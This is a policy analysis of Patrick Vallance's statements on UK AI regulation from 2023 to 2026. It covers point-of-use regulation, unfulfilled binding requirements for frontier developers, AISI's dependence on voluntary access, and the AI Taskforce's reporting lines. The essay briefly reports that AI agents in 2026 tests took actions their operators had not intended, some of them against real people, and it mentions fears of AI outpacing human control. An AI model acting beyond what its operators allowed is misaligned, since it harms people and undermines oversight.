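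He also left out the hardest part, how a government gets access to a model that a company has not released. Clark's committee ran into this problem a year later. By then developers had agreed to submit new models to the institute, and in a statement republished on Wired-Gov, Clark asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not. Naming a company may embarrass it, but does not give the institute access to the model. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also find it awkward to publish findings the company dislikes.

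### Regulating applications

Vallance made his most important statement on policy that morning at the end of his answer about international agreement. He said his own view was that "you would not regulate the advance of the technology", but would think very carefully about the application. Fletcher asked whether he meant regulating the outcomes, and he said yes. He took the same position in his answer on training data.

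The rule works well where the harm depends on the use. A model that sometimes invents facts does little damage when it writes a birthday poem, but could kill somebody when it summarises a patient's allergies. A single standard for the model would be too strict for the poem or too lax for the hospital. A medical regulator already knows how hospital patients can be harmed and can demand evidence about that one use. Regulation at the point of use was also government policy in April 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, gave the standard argument for it in a written answer on Parallel Parliament. Narayan said that AI is a general-purpose technology, so regulators should govern "the vast majority" of systems where people use them.

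But even for ordinary products, the rule can put the burden on the wrong people. A hospital or small employer that buys an AI system usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though these organisations are often less powerful and badly placed to prevent harm. The committee wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. When the fault is in the model itself, that will often be the developer.

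The rule has a bigger gap before any product exists. Suppose a company trains a model and, months before selling it, uses it on the company's own software and experiments. The model can change code and perhaps reach the internet. If it damages something at this stage, the regulators who would normally check a medical or financial product may have nothing to check, because there is no product or customer yet. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risk, argued that companies would use the most advanced systems internally before anybody else could, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned.

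This gap matters more now than it did when Vallance spoke. In October 2026 AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". In several tests that year, AI agents took actions their operators had not intended, and in one of AISI's own tests they acted against real people, as the institute acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Vallance had raised this kind of unexpected behaviour with the MPs, and it is the concern his rule handles worst.

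*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, challenges the rule most directly. Like Vallance, the committee starts with the benefits, citing estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade. But it argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and finds ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. One is insufficient controls on training, containment and the internal use of models before release. Others include having no legal power to get access to models, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to halt deployment. The committee praises AISI but points out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release.

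The committee recommends combining targeted laws for known risks with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It objects to relying on any one of these alone, and does not want rules about development to replace rules about uses.

Some of the pressure for earlier rules comes from outside Parliament. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. OpenAI, a leading developer, says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model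 by rewarding it for success at tasks.) OpenAI does not say there whether a government should impose the requirement, but the requirement would place a condition on the advance of the technology, which Vallance had wanted to leave alone.

The best practical defence of Vallance's rule is that Parliament can decide which AI systems a British hospital may buy, even though it cannot send inspectors into the laboratories in California or Hangzhou that develop them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's legal reach. A British law on training might therefore bind only the few companies that train models in the UK, and encourage them to leave. This is a strong argument against the UK acting alone, but a much weaker one against an international agreement, which Vallance also wanted.

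One reading of the rule closes part of the gap. Vallance had agreed that he meant regulating outcomes, and a model that breaks into somebody's computer during a test has produced an outcome, even if nobody has sold it. Earlier in the same hearing, Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, had asked him about tighter regulation of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities. Vallance defended the research and said the real question was the biosecurity of laboratories, which needed proper regulation and decent standards across the world. He did not apply this to AI, but a government could take the same approach, leaving companies free to build more capable models while setting rules for how they contain and monitor them during training and tests.

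Read this way, the rule is much easier to defend, though it would still prevent a government from stopping a training run on the grounds that the finished model might be too dangerous to contain. Vallance gave the rule in two sentences, in answer to a question about something else, and nobody at the hearing asked him about training or internal use. His wording rules out any regulation of the technology's advance. Narayan's version says "vast majority", which leaves room for exceptions, and by November 2026 the government was moving further towards such exceptions. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans must keep control of AI "at every level", and that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the laboratories (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

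## Statements as science minister and AI Taskforce chair, 2024 to 2026

Rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models had been Labour policy since the party's 2024 election manifesto, more than two years before Burnham addressed MPs in November 2026. Vallance repeated the manifesto promise in the House of Lords on 16 January 2025, while answering for the government on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Matt Clifford's set of 50 recommendations. He spoke for the department in the Lords because the minister in charge of AI sat in the Commons.

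### The case for wide adoption

Vallance spoke to peers that day mostly about using AI. In the debate, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), he said the country needed to "diffuse" AI across the economy and public services, and called it the catalyst for a "public service revolution" that would include the NHS. Lord McNicol, a Labour peer, said that only 25% of small and medium-sized companies were using AI, although 42% wanted to. Vallance replied that the UK has a long tail of companies that do not take up new technologies, and that his successor as GCSA and the National Technology Adviser were due to report on the problem.

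Vallance's emphasis had changed since the 2023 digital review, in which he mostly asked what would help companies develop and sell new technology. A country can gain a lot from a technology it did not invent, if enough of its hospitals and accountants use it, but much of the profit goes abroad. He acknowledged that many of the major AI companies the government would have to work with "are not here". He wanted British start-ups to win more government contracts, which he said was notoriously difficult for them.

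The plan also depended on computing power. Vallance said that two new facilities, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, would increase the UK's AI computing capacity for academics and small companies about thirtyfold once they were fully running that year. Beyond that, the government wanted a twentyfold increase by 2030. (He gave no starting figure for either. If two facilities can multiply capacity by thirty, there cannot have been much of it before.)

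Viscount Stansgate asked whether the new data centres would have enough electricity. Vallance called this "a big and difficult problem" but said the government could already see an answer. It had chosen Culham in Oxfordshire as the first AI growth zone, an area set aside for data centres, because the site already had a large power supply. That is a good reason to start at Culham, but it does not explain how the other sites will get their power.

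In 2023, Vallance had asked for companies to have easier access to public data. He now went a little further, telling peers that a planned national data library should protect privacy and ensure that the value of the data flowed back to the UK and its public services.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked why the government was weakening citizens' rights over decisions made entirely by computers while putting more AI into public services. Vallance agreed that citizens' rights needed proper protection and said the discussion would continue as the data bill went through Parliament, but he did not say whether the bill weakened those rights.

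### A narrow law, a broad law or none

Vallance said that existing regulators should govern "the vast majority" of AI at the point of use, much as he had told MPs in 2023. But because some AI was evolving fast, he said, the government would place "binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models". These requirements would build on the Bletchley and Seoul summits and strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called.

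The requirements are hard to reconcile with his 2023 rule against regulating the advance of the technology, because a duty on a developer can apply before anybody has chosen a use for the model. He may have changed his mind, but any minister answering that day would have had to repeat the manifesto promise, which predated his appointment.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative, wanted a law "much broader than what is currently planned". It would create an AI authority covering every sector, require AI-responsible officers and protect creative workers. A single authority might catch harms that fall between existing regulators, and fragmentation was the first problem Vallance's own review had identified. Vallance agreed that there was "a significant challenge" and said the government had to deliver the plan rather than talk about it, but he neither accepted nor rejected the proposed authority.

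Another Conservative, Lord Vaizey, told the House that legislation was "the last thing we need". He had served in the 2010 coalition government, and said its central digital service made rapid progress until individual departments got its powers and obstructed the work. He asked for a central function to push the plan through. Vallance replied that the plan was "the same sort of problem" as the Vaccine Taskforce, and again talked about deadlines. He did not respond to the remark about legislation, although his government had promised some.

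The two answers are better evidence of Vallance's interest in getting the plan carried out from the centre than of a lack of interest in legislation, since a minister has little to say about a bill his government has not drafted. Eighteen months later, Burnham made him chair of a unit very like the one Vaizey had described.

### What became of the binding requirements

MPs asked Vallance for details at a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing on 11 February 2025 (*Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, thought the government was trying to regulate the technology rather than its use, and said that you regulate the car, not the wheel. Vallance disagreed, saying that the government was regulating use. The exception would be the most advanced frontier models, "as you go towards artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that can match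 people at most intellectual work. He said forecasts of its arrival ranged from a year or two to a decade or more, but did not say which he believed.

Vallance told Wrigley that over-regulating a fast-moving technology kills it, "but if you miss it, you have a problem as well". As in 2023, he did not say which danger was worse.

Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, asked how the bill was progressing and whether it would strengthen the testing of models before release. Vallance said the government was committed to a bill, which would follow a consultation, apply only to frontier AI and put the institute on a statutory footing. He could not give dates. Pearce then asked whether Donald Trump's repeal of the previous administration's AI order had affected the drafting. Vallance replied that "there is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like.

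Putting a body on a statutory footing means that Parliament establishes it in law, which makes it harder for a later minister to close. The body gains no power over companies unless the law also grants it. If a developer plans to release a new model in two weeks, the institute can ask to test it, but the developer can refuse or hand the model over two days before the launch. Only a legal duty to cooperate would change that, and Vallance did not say whether the bill would contain one. He stressed instead that the big companies wanted to work with the institute and had already responded to its findings.

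That is reassuring only about the companies that were cooperating. At the same hearing, Vallance welcomed DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as a sign that more than a handful of companies would build large language models. This strengthens the case for a legal duty, because a government is less able to rely on the goodwill of a few companies when there are more developers.

Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked whether the UK would diverge from the European Union. Vallance said it was "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke rules for a global technology. As in the 2023 review, he expected early divergence to give way to harmonised rules. This is a sensible argument for making British rules compatible with those of other countries, but it can also become a reason to keep waiting, especially when the United States has just repealed some of its own rules.

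Three days after the hearing, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Vallance had used the old name throughout his evidence.

In June a peer asked what assessment the government had made of the harm AI might do if it was left unregulated. In his written answer of 23 June, on Parallel Parliament, Vallance pointed out that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI, but he gave no assessment of the harm. He wrote that advanced systems posed "distinct opportunities and risks" and that the government was "developing legislative proposals" on which it would consult "in due course". He no longer used the words "binding requirements".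 Officials usually draft such answers, so the change of wording is poor evidence of Vallance's own views, but after five months the government still had no date even for a consultation.

Other ministers later answered some of these questions in the Lords. Baroness Lloyd responded to the debate on superintelligence on 29 January 2026, and Lord Leong answered a question on 3 February.

The promised requirements were not yet in force in November 2026, when *Guardrails for growth* found that AISI still depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres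 and IT providers. That bill would help a hospital withstand an attack by an AI system, but the announcement contained no bill to control how developers train or test such systems.

### Jobs

By early 2026 the government had set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit to do much of the planning that Vallance had urged in 2023. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, described it to peers on 3 March, at a hearing published as the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The unit would collect evidence on jobs and get the Treasury and other departments to work to one plan. A separate programme aimed to teach AI skills to 10 million people, about a third of the workforce, by 2030 and had reached 1 million.

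Kendall, a history graduate, also compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. Vallance had used the comparison in 2023 to describe output that fell and later recovered, while Kendall used it to describe how decisions by government and others eventually improved workers' pay, protections and conditions. Her version is more useful for a minister because it does not assume that the benefits arrive on their own. She expected AI to free teachers and others from routine tasks and to create jobs nobody could yet imagine, but she told the committee that some jobs would go.

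Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a Labour peer, said one in six young people was unemployed and graduate vacancies were dropping by about 70%. She asked what another government unit would achieve, how many people worked in it, and whether it would do more than research. Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, said the team was growing and would work in the open with academics, employers and unions. He did not say how many people worked there, and mostly described how the unit would consult.

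Vallance sat beside them but did not speak on jobs, because the chair had directed the questions to Kendall. Earlier, in a discussion of research funding, he had said AI would change "every single aspect of academic research" and had therefore argued for a funding system that lets researchers from different disciplines work together more easily.

### Who runs the AI Taskforce

Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that peers used an urgent question to press Burnham's government on funding and strategy for AI and science when it abolished DSIT in July 2026. Two days after that report, the government announced the AI Taskforce in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Taskforce is meant to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, and it also leads public sector adoption of AI. According to the announcement, its work should lead to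 better public services, growth and prosperity.

The reporting lines are complicated:

| Person | Position | Relationship to the Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | Prime Minister | Vallance reports directly to him |
| Patrick Vallance | Chair | Chairs the Taskforce |
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister, attends Cabinet | Leads the Taskforce, which reports to him |
| Antonia Romeo | Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant | The Taskforce also reports to her |
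| Ollie Ilott | Director general, a senior civil servant | Leads the Taskforce as an official |

Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported Ilott's appointment in August. The Taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside Number 10.

The government said it had learned from the Vaccine Taskforce that a unit needs "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". In Vallance's account of that success, one person was in charge of the whole programme. Accountability is less clear in the new arrangement. If Narayan wanted an AI assistant in every jobcentre by the spring and Vallance thought the software was not ready, Vallance could not order the officials to stop, because they answer to Narayan and Romeo. He could, however, take his objection to Burnham. In that respect his position resembles his old one as GCSA, when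 he had access to the Prime Minister but little power to command anybody. Burnham also made him chair of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor on the same day, so the AI work is not his only job.

Vallance had told the Lords committee in March that if government backs five companies and three of them collapse, that is "the price of success for innovation". He said the National Audit Office and the chair of the Commons committee that examines public spending were receptive to the idea. It is a good principle for investment, where two big successes can pay for three failures, but it works less well for public services. A person whose benefits stop because of a faulty AI system gets nothing from the systems that work, so the Taskforce will need a lower tolerance for failure there.

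Responsibility for AISI moved to the same central office. The government did not say that the institute would report to the Taskforce or to Vallance. The move brings AISI's findings closer to the Prime Minister, but the office that promotes AI across the public sector now also houses the body that looks for faults in the models. A bad test result could delay a project that others in the office have promised to deliver. DSIT had a similar conflict, since it also had to promote AI while it was responsible for AISI.

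In September the Taskforce gained a security adviser, Jade Leung, who had helped establish AISI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung also became vice-chair of AISI and, for personal reasons, gave up full-time posts as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. Vallance, whose own expertise is in medicine, therefore has an expert on AI safety to consult. But the government as a whole probably has less of Leung's time than before, and it had not named a new adviser to the Prime Minister when it made the announcement.

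### The warnings of late 2026

In his statement on his appointment, Vallance said the potential to transform public services, drive growth and improve lives was "immense", and that he intended to "make sure we deliver on it". He did not mention risk, but ministers and officials rarely dwell on danger in a press release for a new growth unit. Burnham's statement in the same release went no further than saying that the opportunities were huge "if we get it right".

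By 30 November Burnham sounded very different, telling MPs that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, which he called a dangerous tipping point. The worry is that AI systems will do the research needed to build better AI systems, which will then do the next round. With each round, people would do less of the work and have less chance of noticing a fault. AISI had briefed him in a letter, which he asked it to publish. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

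Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency of the group in 2027. Under its four guardrails, developers would face independent checks and report incidents quickly, people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in, and the technology would be kept from people who would misuse it. The guardrails go well beyond regulation at the point of use, because several of them would apply while a developer was still building a model. However, they are aims for a negotiation, and Burnham has not said what would happen to a developer that ignored them. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

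Narayan's public statements changed too. In September he called on countries to "harden and build defenses" against AI risks (Ahmed (2026), *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). A few days later he complained that politicians were too gloomy about AI and wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (Politics Home (2026), *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*). In early December he suggested that he was worried AI could lead to human extinction (Lynch (2026), *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

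These positions are compatible, since somebody can think that extinction is possible and worth worrying about while objecting to colleagues who treat it as the likely outcome. But the emphasis moved a long way in two months, in the same direction as the Prime Minister's. Narayan's practical advice remained modest. Woollacott (2026), in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*, reported that he told radio listeners to consider a second account in case an attack cut off their money. That might help a household through a bad week, but it would not address the danger he had spoken of the day before.

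Neither man's warning should be attributed to Vallance. He reports to Burnham and works with Narayan, but his appointment statement came four months before Burnham's speech, and Burnham's office mentioned neither him nor the Taskforce when it announced the new committee and the guardrails. Burnham gave the work on international safety standards to AISI. How much of the government's safety policy Vallance will handle depends on how the Taskforce and the new Cabinet committee divide the work, which the government has not explained in either announcement.
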